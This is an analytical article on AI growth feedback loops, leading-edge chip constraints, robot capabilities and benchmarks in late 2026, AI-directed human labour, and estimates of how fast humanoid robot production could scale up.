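For the industry as a whole, a third source of growth is AI's rising share of leading-edge wafers, which will run out. If leading-edge factory capacity and the computing power from each wafer both grow by 30% a year, AI's computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year at a constant share. To keep up 2.5-fold growth, AI would have to increase its share of the wafers by nearly half every year. Starting from 12% in 2025, it would be using almost all of them by about 2030. Growth would then fall to 1.7-fold a year, and computing power would double every 16 months instead of every nine,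 unless factories expanded or chips improved faster. AI itself might help with both, through the chip technology and chip production loops.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over chip research. Forethought estimates that each doubling of all research inputs has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, which would make r about 5 in the terms used for software. But those inputs include laboratories and test equipment as well as people's thinking, and AI would directly supply only the thinking. Progress should also get harder as chips approach physical limits. Forethought still expects r to stay above 1, and gives the loop a 65% chance of accelerating on its own.

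Even with a high r, the loop can be slow, because chipmakers can take years to adopt a new machine. ASML has developed a more precise EUV machine, called High-NA, and Intel has begun using it in production. TSMC plans to wait until 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

In the chip production loop, robots do the physical work. The case for acceleration is simpler here because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. This means r is 1 even if the technology never improves, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce raw materials could reduce r below 1, but in the past, innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

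The table shows Forethought's odds for each loop, alone and in combination. The last column shows the room for growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

| Loop | Chance of accelerating alone | Chance together with the earlier loops | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | – | 12 |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | 6 |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% | 5 |

If the loops were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of the first two accelerated and a 97% chance that at least one of the three did. Forethought's lower figures make sense if the loops could fail for the same reasons.

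The 12 orders of magnitude for software are the trillionfold gain estimated by comparing AI training with human learning. For chip technology, Forethought expects about two of the six orders of magnitude to come from the present kind of chip. The other four would require approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a conventional computer must use to erase a bit of information. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that pace, even the first two orders of magnitude would take about 18 years, so the chip technology loop would need to speed up research a great deal to matter soon.

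The five orders of magnitude for chip production come from the energy available on Earth. A rough check suggests that such an increase is physically possible. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the same ratio, the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 22 gigawatts. A hundred thousand times that power is roughly 600 times the world's present electricity generation, or a little over 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

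Forethought calls all these numbers very rough, and the software figure is the least certain. Even if software could improve by only six orders of magnitude and chip technology by only two, adding the five from chip production would still give 13, or ten trillionfold. Over the next decade, lead times are much more likely than physical limits to slow AI progress.

In Forethought's gradual scenario, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate AI progress without chip production. Because new factories take years to build, AI at first progresses about as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, then speeds up until effective compute doubles within months. Forethought thinks production might eventually grow even faster, since fruit flies can double their numbers, including their brains, in days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, so the comparison is weak evidence of how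 fast anyone could build a chip factory.

### Would a shortage of chips hold back the rest of industry?

Robots and automated factories would need chips too. People who model a fully automated economy disagree about whether this need would stop industry from doubling every year. Some think leading-edge chips could well be the bottleneck, because chip-making is unusually complex, has long lead times, and may not expand fast enough even with more money. Others reply that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them and could start building new chip factories earlier.

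The claim about capital holds if AI is about as efficient as the brain. Suppose matching a brain takes 10^15 operations a second. A server with eight current AI chips does about 30 times as many. It can also run day and night, while a person works 2,000 hours a year, so it could replace about 130 workers. Including its share of the data centre, the server costs about $425,000, or $3,300 per worker replaced. American production relies on buildings, machines and infrastructure worth about $34 trillion, or roughly $210,000 per worker. Computing would then add less than 2% to the capital the economy needs.

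But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of about 10,000, and AI could be less efficient than a brain. If replacing a worker took a hundred times as much computing power, the hardware would cost $330,000 per worker, more than all the other capital combined. A shortage of chips would then slow everything down, at least until AI became more efficient.

Spending more can also make up for long lead times, up to a point. If chip output is to double every year and a factory takes two years to build, the factories under construction at any moment must have three times the capacity of all the existing ones, or fifteen times if a factory takes four years. With computing at 2% of capital, an economy could support this easily in the two-year case. The four-year case would be a strain, because unfinished computing projects would tie up nearly a third as much capital as everything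 else.

Money helps less at the start of the supply chain. ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, has nearly sold out for 2027 and still plans to expand capacity by only 30% that year. It can't expand much faster than its suppliers, who in turn need machines from other suppliers. Robots that could assemble a chip factory wouldn't help much without the machines that go inside it.

The first three doublings of the chip supply for AI and robots might be easier than the fourth. If AI and robots use 12% of leading-edge logic chips, the companies that make them can double that share three times, to 24%, 48% and 96%, by outbidding phone and computer makers. The fourth doubling would require manufacturing capacity that doesn't yet exist. At one doubling a year, chipmakers would have about three years to build it, which is long enough to add equipment to existing factories but too short to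 build most new ones, unless construction started before the boom.

Memory would run short sooner. AI already uses almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although manufacturers could make more by converting lines that produce ordinary memory. The upcurious newsletter forecasts that AI will use about 20% of all memory wafers in 2026, so that share could double only about twice.

Some of the new demand could also go to older kinds of chip. The circuits that control a robot's motors don't need the most advanced factories, and chipmakers could expand production of older chips without waiting for EUV machines. The shortage would mainly affect the chips that run the AI models.

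Both sides could therefore be right about different periods. Once the slack ran out, a shortage of leading-edge chips could plausibly hold growth below one doubling a year for several years. A permanent limit is less likely, because a rich automated economy could start building factories far ahead of demand, and better software would let each robot or AI worker run on fewer chips.

### When industrial growth would start to speed up AI

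More industry would in turn mean more computing power for AI. But this feedback would have little effect at first, because AI is still small compared with the world economy and can grow by taking resources from other uses.

AI companies and their suppliers are on course to spend on chips and data centres at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI, or almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year. If total spending grew that fast, it would reach about 8% of today's world output in 2030. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, so AI would take up about a third of that investment. Beyond that point, AI spending could hardly keep growing much faster than industry as a whole. If spending grew by 30% a year instead, it would reach that level in about 2034.

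On present trends, industrial growth would therefore start to matter for AI around 2030, roughly when AI would run out of leading-edge wafers to take from other buyers. If industry then began to double every year and chips kept improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow about 2.6-fold a year, almost exactly the recent pace. An industrial explosion would therefore at first do more to sustain the growth in AI's computing power than to speed it up. For computing power to grow faster, industry would have to double in much less than a year, or AI would have to find ways to improve chips more quickly.

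The first benefits would also arrive at different times. Suppose that capable robots became plentiful in 2030 and worked no faster than today's builders. New data centres would open in 2031 or 2032 and large power plants in 2032 or 2033, but new leading-edge chip factories would not produce much until 2034 or 2035. Extra electricity would be of limited use while chips were scarce. Robots working around the clock and better designs could shorten these delays. In Forethought's fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and hardware lead times shrink before the software gains run out.

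## Why would people have to build the first capable robots?

Nobody has made a robot that can build a chip factory or a power plant, and the first ones will have to come from factories that people run. In late 2026, the best robots can sort car parts and sometimes unfold a T-shirt. Even at Unitree, a Chinese company that sells tens of thousands of robots a year, people do most of the assembly. If AI learned tomorrow to control any machine as well as a skilled worker does, it would have very few suitable machines to control, while billions of people could already do physical work.

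### What robots can do in late 2026

Two ways of controlling robots have improved quickly this year. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, can also control a robot by writing code for it.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in November. The company had already tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on car production lines in Hungary and Germany (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line would need them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a companion model kept track of the job. The robots succeeded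 96% of the time.

According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many times the robots tried it or how fast the line ran. This makes the 96% success rate hard to interpret. Both 24 successes in 25 attempts and 960 in 1,000 would give that figure, but the smaller sample would be compatible with a true rate as low as 80%. The definition of success also matters. If a success is one correctly placed bracket and a container holds 20, the robots would fill fewer than half of the containers without a mistake (0.96^20 ≈ 0.44). If a success is a whole container, a worker would have to correct only one container in 25.

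Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, says a few weeks of extra training greatly improved the model, and that performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real line. The small drop is encouraging because robots often do much worse outside the laboratory. But the robots only sorted the brackets, and fitting parts together is usually harder.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised ten tasks five times each and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then tried each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

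Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in a combined 90 attempts, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

The conveyor task is the closest to factory work. Ten successes in ten tries is a good result, but the true success rate could be as low as about 70%. A real G1 would have to repeat the job thousands of times a week while its motors heated up and its joints wore down. Simulations also only approximate how real parts slide, catch and bend.

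Success rates on physical robots are lower but rising fast. In Ember-0, a benchmark run by the robot infrastructure company XDOF, a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese report. It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had done on this benchmark before. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

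Robots are even further behind people on speed and cost. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on another real-robot benchmark, RoboDojo-RC. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in fees for running the model. A worker paid $30 an hour would cost $15 for that half hour and would probably finish much sooner.

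Playground, which ranks robot-control systems, calculates that if progress continues for another year at the pace since September, the top system would complete nine in ten of these tasks, at $12 and about three minutes per task. At the average pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. The faster pace is based on only three months of data, and most of the jump came from two models that appeared eight days apart, so it is too early to tell which forecast is closer.

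Language models also react slowly. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese article on GPT-6 Astra, describes an attempt to have the model directly control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second. The robot walked for only five seconds. Robot arms are easier to control, because Astra only has to decide where the gripper should go and a conventional program works out the joint angles.

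### Are robot hands good enough?

Some of these failures may be due to the robots' bodies rather than their software, as Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors and can distinguish textures that differ by a few nanometres. The magazine quotes an article on robot dexterity that mentions one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another, from Unitree, with 94. Robot hands are often weak as well. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow hand, a well-known five-fingered design, only 4.

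If the hardware is the problem, robots would be unable to do some human tasks even with perfect control, and better hands would take time to develop. AI could suggest how to space the sensors in an artificial skin, but engineers would still have to put the skin through a month of hard use to learn whether it lasts. Inference Magazine expects very capable AI to reduce the number of such tests without eliminating them. The speed of development would then depend on how quickly engineers could build and test prototypes.

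Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that hardware is not the bottleneck. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have only two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch. Binder concludes that simple grippers will be able to do many tasks once AI can control them competently.

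A reader of the Inference Magazine article similarly argues that since people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, an AI that had gone through a true intelligence explosion should manage at least as well. On this view, AI could do useful physical work by operating such robots, without needing years of robotics research first.

These examples are better evidence that simple hardware can do skilled work than that it can work quickly. Binder says that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, which suggests that it was slower or more expensive than working by hand. The wearer of a split hook also gets some feedback from the pull of the cable on the shoulder, and many wearers have a healthy other hand. Still, a factory whose robots worked at half a person's speed could use twice as many or run them through the night, so clumsy hands would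 often raise the cost of automated production without preventing it.

Google DeepMind's results for its previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, give each side some support. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an Apollo robot with five-fingered hands succeeded 32% of the time at a task with a dustpan, 40% with a ziplock bag and 44% at tying a rubbish bag. A robot with two-finger grippers reached 74% at general picking and placing, but those tasks were probably easier, so the scores don't show which kind of hand is better.

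The light bulb results are more informative. The five-fingered hands unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. They evidently had enough strength and grip to turn a bulb, but screwing one in also requires lining up the thread, which depends on touch, control or both. GPT-6 Astra had similar trouble with a robot arm. According to 机器之心, it put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

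To help separate the two explanations, a person could operate the same arm remotely, using only its camera feed, and try to fit the puzzle piece. If the person usually succeeded, the arm would be good enough and the AI would have to improve. If the person failed too, the robot would need better fingers or more sensors.

Recent progress supports Binder. A better model doubled success on Ember-0 in two months, without anyone having to invent a new hand. Expensive hardware isn't always necessary. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a robot arm, which 机器之心 prices at about $150, and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. After five rounds, the result was remarkably good. But an error of a millimetre matters much less in a brushstroke than in the placement of a gear.

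Engineers can also change the work to suit the robot. A drill has a handle because people hold it, and Binder suggests mounting such tools directly on a robot's arm. Control software already adapts to unusual bodies fairly easily. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that one of its models can learn to operate a completely new type of robot from a few hours of data. But someone has to redesign the tools and products, and until then the first general-purpose robots would work in factories designed for people. That is why Forethought expects many of them to be humanoid.

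### How Unitree makes its robots

*I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* (Chen, 2026) describes a November visit to Unitree's plant in Hangzhou. In the building where Unitree makes the motors for its robots' joints, Chen saw one or two new automated lines. The rest of the floor was full of people working at old-fashioned winding machines, which wrap copper wire around a motor's core.

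A Unitree video with 28 million views shows a humanoid doing assembly work in the company's own factory, which the company calls "an actual deployment". But in its stock market prospectus, quoted by Chen, Unitree describes the project as a pilot and says that assembly is "currently mainly manual".

Chen correctly calculates that Unitree has only about $50 of machinery for each robot it makes in a year. Unitree made almost 32,000 robots in 2025, and its machinery had a book value of about $1.7 million at the end of that year, which comes to $53 per robot. Since machines last for years, their cost per robot over their lifetime would be lower, at about $5 if they lasted ten years at the same output.

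But the $50 figure probably understates the machinery needed to make a humanoid. About 26,000 of the 32,000 robots were robot dogs. Book value also usually falls as machines age, so buying the same equipment new would probably cost more. Most importantly, the figure shows how little machinery final assembly needs, but leaves out the machinery of Unitree's suppliers. Materials and parts made up 82% of the cost of making the robots, and the factories that produce chips, batteries and bearings need far more equipment than a room of people with winding machines.

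Unitree has little financial reason to automate. Labour was 8% of the cost of making its robots in 2025, so halving it would save only 4%. The company is building a motor line that it expects to remove 57% of the labour that goes into each motor, yet this would make one of its robot models just 1.7% cheaper to produce. Chen estimates that in the United States, labour would be about 40% of the cost and the robots would cost about 50% more to make. An American manufacturer would therefore gain more from automation. In a boom, even Unitree might automate because it couldn't hire enough people.

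Most of Unitree's customers don't use its humanoids to make things either. Research and education brought in three quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, while factories and other industrial work brought in less than 5%. In a 2025 slide, the company said it expected humanoids to do 80% of unfamiliar tasks with 80% success within two to three years, possibly as early as 2027. That would be a great advance, but an assembly job often has many steps. A robot that got each step right 80% of the time would finish a ten-step job without a mistake only 11% of the time.

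### People working to an AI's instructions

Before robots are ready, AI could raise physical production by telling people what to do. Forethought calls this AI-directed human labour and expects it to be the first stage of an industrial explosion, followed by fully automated factories and eventually tiny machines that build things at the atomic scale. This first stage could start early because it needs only better AI and some ordinary electronics.

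Workers would carry sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could follow what each of them was doing. If someone winding a motor by hand crossed one loop of wire over another, the AI would tell them through an earpiece before the motor went into a robot. After watching hundreds of people, it would also learn the fastest way to feed the wire and teach that method to the others.

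The same recordings could help the AI run the whole factory. It might notice that finished motors pile up at the next station, where people are waiting for bearings, and move some of the winders there until the bearings arrive. On a large construction project, it could track thousands of people from many companies and change the schedule as soon as a delivery was late, so electricians would spend less time waiting for another contractor to finish a wall. This could shorten the construction of data centres and chip factories, but it wouldn't speed up the delivery of lithography machines, which can take more than a year.

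Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold:

- More productive workers could double it. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within single firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better-run organisations could triple it, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average one.
- More manual workers could double it again, as people whose office work AI had taken over moved into physical jobs.

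The three factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. It presents the whole estimate as a rough research note.

### Is a tenfold gain realistic?

Doubling each worker's output would mean raising everyone to the top of the range those studies found. Some of the gap between workers comes from knowledge, which an AI could share, but some comes from strength, eyesight, age or years of practice with the same tool. Wages also vary between regions and employers for reasons unrelated to skill, so the range from $13 to $26 is weak evidence of a twofold difference in ability. On an assembly line, one faster worker doesn't help much unless the others speed up too. But Forethought points out that AI might find better methods than any worker uses today.

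The threefold gain from better organisation is the largest factor and probably the most doubtful. An AI could copy a top firm's schedules and methods, but not its newer machines, its location or its brand. Economists often measure a firm's productivity by the value of its sales, so a company that can charge high prices looks productive even if its workers make no more goods per hour. The best firms also tend to attract the best workers, so this factor partly overlaps with the first. The firms that matter most for chips and robots may already be well run, and TSMC, for example, has no better chip manufacturer to copy.

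Unitree gives some evidence that better organisation can reduce the labour needed to build robots. Chen calculates that its labour per robot roughly halved in about two years after 2023, with very little machinery. The company credits larger scale, standardised processes and more skilled staff. But Unitree was young and growing quickly, and a mature manufacturer has probably already made many of the same improvements.

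Binder thinks it plausible that more people would move into factory work during a robotics boom, because physical goods would become more valuable and making them would pay better. If AI were also lowering the pay for office work, the incentive to switch would be strong. About 13 million Americans work in manufacturing and about 8 million in construction, so doubling both would take another 21 million people, or roughly one in seven people in the rest of the workforce.

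Many people would still be unable or unwilling to take factory work. A factory may be hundreds of kilometres away, some people can't stand for eight hours, and others would rather work in care or teaching. Few accountants would look for factory work until AI had taken over much of accounting, whereas better instructions could help existing factory workers as soon as the AI was good enough.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the extra workers would have machines to use. A simple formula gives a sense of how much this matters:

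output ∝ quality of organisation × labour^0.5 × machinery^0.5

The exponent of 0.5 for labour is based on Forethought's statement that labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing machinery and buildings. Better organisation raises output directly because it makes better use of both people and machines. If the number of workers doubles and each does twice as much, labour quadruples, but output only doubles if the machinery stays the same.

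The table compares Forethought's figures with a more cautious case in which each factor is 1.5:

| | Forethought's figures | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.5 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Gain if machinery grows along with labour | 12 | 3.4 |
| Gain with machinery fixed | 6 | 2.3 |

The cautious figures are only illustrative, but they suggest the early gain could easily be closer to twofold or sixfold than to tenfold. The gain would also vary between industries. A workshop that operates eight hours a day could hire a second team to use the same machines at night, but a chip factory already runs around the clock, so more people would add little. Unitree could perhaps triple its final assembly fairly quickly, but it would need three times as many parts, so its slowest suppliers would limit its output.

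### What would slow it down, and why it happens only once

Workers would still need practice to carry out an AI's instructions well. An AI can tell a new welder that the torch is moving too fast, but the welder still needs weeks to learn the right speed. Experienced workers may also slow down at first when they switch to a new method. A mistake by the AI could spread to every factory at once, so a careful company would test each change on a few workers first.

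Workers would have to accept an AI that watched and listened to them all day. Some might welcome it, especially if it prevented accidents or raised their pay. Others would object to the surveillance, or to employers using it to make them work faster. They might also suspect, with reason, that they were training their replacements. 机器之心 describes an experiment in which a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University recorded a person doing a new task and gave the video to GPT-6 Astra, which then did the task with a robot arm on the first attempt. Cameras throughout a factory would record millions of such demonstrations.

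The law could slow adoption too. In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has to agree before the employer introduces technology that monitors their behaviour or performance. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it monitors workers or assigns tasks based on their behaviour, which brings extra duties. Safety rules may also require a qualified person to do electrical work, however good the spoken instructions a novice could follow. Governments could relax some of these rules in an emergency, but if an employer ignored its workers' objections, they might quit or turn off the cameras.

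Even if all this went well, output per worker would stop growing much once every firm used the best methods and most of the willing office workers had moved, because people can only work so fast and raising a new worker takes about two decades. Self-replicating factories that doubled every year would match a tenfold increase (about 3.3 doublings) in a little over three years and then keep growing.

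The machines that people built during the boom would still be useful after it ended. If AI-directed workers could make robots at six times the normal rate, they would make a normal year's output in two months. Capable robots could then take over the easiest jobs while people moved to the ones that robots still did badly. Forethought expects people's share of physical work to shrink gradually as robots improve.

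## How fast could robot production grow with human workers?

Once a company has a robot that can do most manual work, the limit becomes how many copies people can make. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate this for Epoch AI, assuming that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers have no help from capable robots or superintelligent AI. Based on how fast producers expanded in past emergencies, such as the Second World War, they estimate that the world could be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year three years after demand took off. Accounting for the factories, workers and parts that robot makers would need lowers this to perhaps 5 to 10 million, compared with about 16,000 made in 2025.

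### How many robots the world makes now

Denain and Rivière estimate production for five kinds of robot:

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

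If this trend continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it starts from almost nothing. A company can go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand by hiring people and renting a bigger workshop, but going from 500,000 to a million takes new factories and new suppliers. Most buyers also want today's humanoids for research or marketing, so sales are a poor measure of demand for robots that do useful work. The trend is still some evidence, since few companies have invested in automated lines for humanoids and easy gains remain.

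They trust the trend for quadrupeds more. Customers buy these robots for inspection and security, and Chinese makers sell basic models for about $1,600, over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges. Production of robotic arms, a mature product, grows slowly, although China's manufacturing boom restarted growth in the 2010s after a long plateau.

In 2026 so far, by contrast, humanoids have roughly kept to their trend but quadrupeds have not. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 figure, or a doubling about every seven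 months.

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and of more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). The highest figure, more than 40,000 for China, comes from a Chinese industry report cited in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). Growth rates are only meaningful when both counts come from the same series. Comparing the 40,000 with the research firm Omdia's count of 13,000 for all of 2025 (cited by Fortune, 2026) would suggest that annualized production had grown sixfold in a year.

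Most humanoids still don't do factory work. Counterpoint Research estimates that entertainment, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses for 5%, or about 4,000 robots combined. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and public venues, according to Eastmoney's Chinese news item *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). This growth shows that companies can expand assembly quickly, but not that the robots are worth buying for their labour.

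Growth in quadruped robot production appears to have slowed in 2026. *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that about 35,000 were shipped in the first half of the year and that Counterpoint Research expects a little over 90,000 for the full year. Doubling every ten months from 81,000 in 2025 would have given about 186,000. The 2025 and 2026 figures may use different definitions of quadrupeds, but the figures for Unitree, the largest maker, also suggest a slowdown. Unitree had 37% of first-half shipments, or about 13,000 robots, which is the same pace as the roughly 26,000 it made in 2025.

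### How fast producers expand in an emergency

Denain and Rivière want to know what would happen after a demand shock, a sudden, large rise in demand that pushes producers to expand as fast as they can. They collected cases in which war caused a demand shock for a complex product. In the table, growth of 2.8-fold means that producers made 2.8 times as much as in the year before. The last column divides growth after the shock by growth before it.

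| Case | Annual growth before | Annual growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |
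| Small piloted (FPV) drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière give a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. American synthetic rubber grew faster than anything else in the table, but building the industry from almost nothing took four years, even with huge sums of government money. Drone makers in the Ukraine war began in small workshops without proper factories and reached more than two million drones a year.

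The estimate for robots multiplies their current annual growth factor by this range, 1.4 to 2.2. Production of quadrupeds now doubles every ten months, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. This would rise to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, doubling about every five to seven months. Production of arms, drones and wheeled robots would double roughly every 10 to 16 months.

Suppose the demand shock comes at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid production will by then have slowed to one doubling every nine months and reached about 200,000 a year. This still looks realistic, since production in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of 64,000, and doubling every nine months from there would bring it to about 230,000 by the end of 2027. Three years of wartime acceleration would then raise production to 10 to 30 million a year. For quadrupeds, the same method gives 15 to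 60 million, but it starts from 500,000 a year at the end of 2027, which now looks too high.

The upper figure for humanoids would require faster growth than any of the wartime cases achieved. Doubling every nine months is 2.5-fold growth a year, and a speed-up of 2.2 would raise this to 5.5-fold a year for three years in a row. Even synthetic rubber grew only 4.65-fold. Of the six cases, only American tanks were already growing quickly before the shock, so there is little evidence that an emergency multiplies fast growth by as much as it does slow growth.

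### Is war a fair comparison?

A robot that could replace a worker might create stronger incentives to expand production than a war does. Billions of people do physical work, so a company that could sell a cheap substitute would have a huge number of potential customers and investors. Manufacturers could therefore spend more than a wartime ministry could on removing each bottleneck.

But governments at war can do things that companies can't. The United States converted car factories to make military vehicles, whereas a robot company would have to buy such a factory or persuade its owner that robots will earn more than cars. A wartime supplier also knows that the government will buy everything it makes. Production fell sharply as soon as the wars ended. A gear manufacturer that feared a similar collapse in demand for robots would hesitate to build a plant that takes ten years to pay for itself.

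Demand for robots may also rise gradually. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a robot company whose machines worked but were still far from ubiquitous six years later. The likely reasons were thin profits, the labour of maintaining the robots and the engineering needed to make them more reliable and easier to repair. Waymo's self-driving cars also work, but the company will still need years to build up its fleet. Buyers of humanoids will probably start with a few, find out how often they break and wait for a better model if one is due soon. A robot has to cost less than the worker it replaces, including repairs, whereas a fighter plane had to be good enough to fight the enemy's.

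Denain and Rivière leave open whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic. The cases show that factories can keep up very fast growth for years if someone keeps buying, but not which part of a robot would run out first.

### Factories and workers

Most robots are built in factories, and production can't rise much above its trend until new factories open. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. Denain and Rivière consider it a good guide to how long a robot factory would take, because assembling a car is mechanically similar to assembling a humanoid. They expect a robot factory in China to take six to nine months if money is unlimited, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

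Western companies could save time by converting car plants to make robots. Ford switched a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Tesla is now attempting a similar conversion for robots at its Fremont factory. *Tesla shares first look at Optimus pilot production line in Fremont Factory* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a pilot line for the company's Optimus humanoid in the space where it used to build Model S and Model X cars. Tesla's target for Fremont is a million robots a year, but in 2025 it shipped a few hundred humanoids at most.

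To estimate how much factory space the world would need, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a plant of 70,000 square feet that belongs to the American robot maker Agility. Agility wants to make 10,000 humanoids a year there. If it achieves 60% of that, it will make 6,000, or about 0.09 per square foot. Ten million humanoids a year would then take:

10 million / 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet.

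That is about 10 square kilometres, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The estimate depends on Agility's target for RoboFab, which currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, far below that target. But car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and a humanoid is much smaller than a car, so 0.09 robots per square foot a year seems reasonable for a factory that runs well. According to AutoSpies' *Tesla Targets Production Of 10 Million Optimus Robots Annually* (2026), Tesla plans 5.2 million square feet of new buildings in Texas and eventually 10 million robots a year. If all of the production took place in those buildings, Tesla would need to make about 20 times as many robots per square foot as Denain and Rivière assume.

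Building the 20 factories would take about 40,000 people, or 2,000 per factory. Running them would take another 40,000 if robot factories resemble battery plants, or 80,000 to 120,000 if they resemble car plants. Most of these jobs need no advanced skills, so companies could train people during construction.

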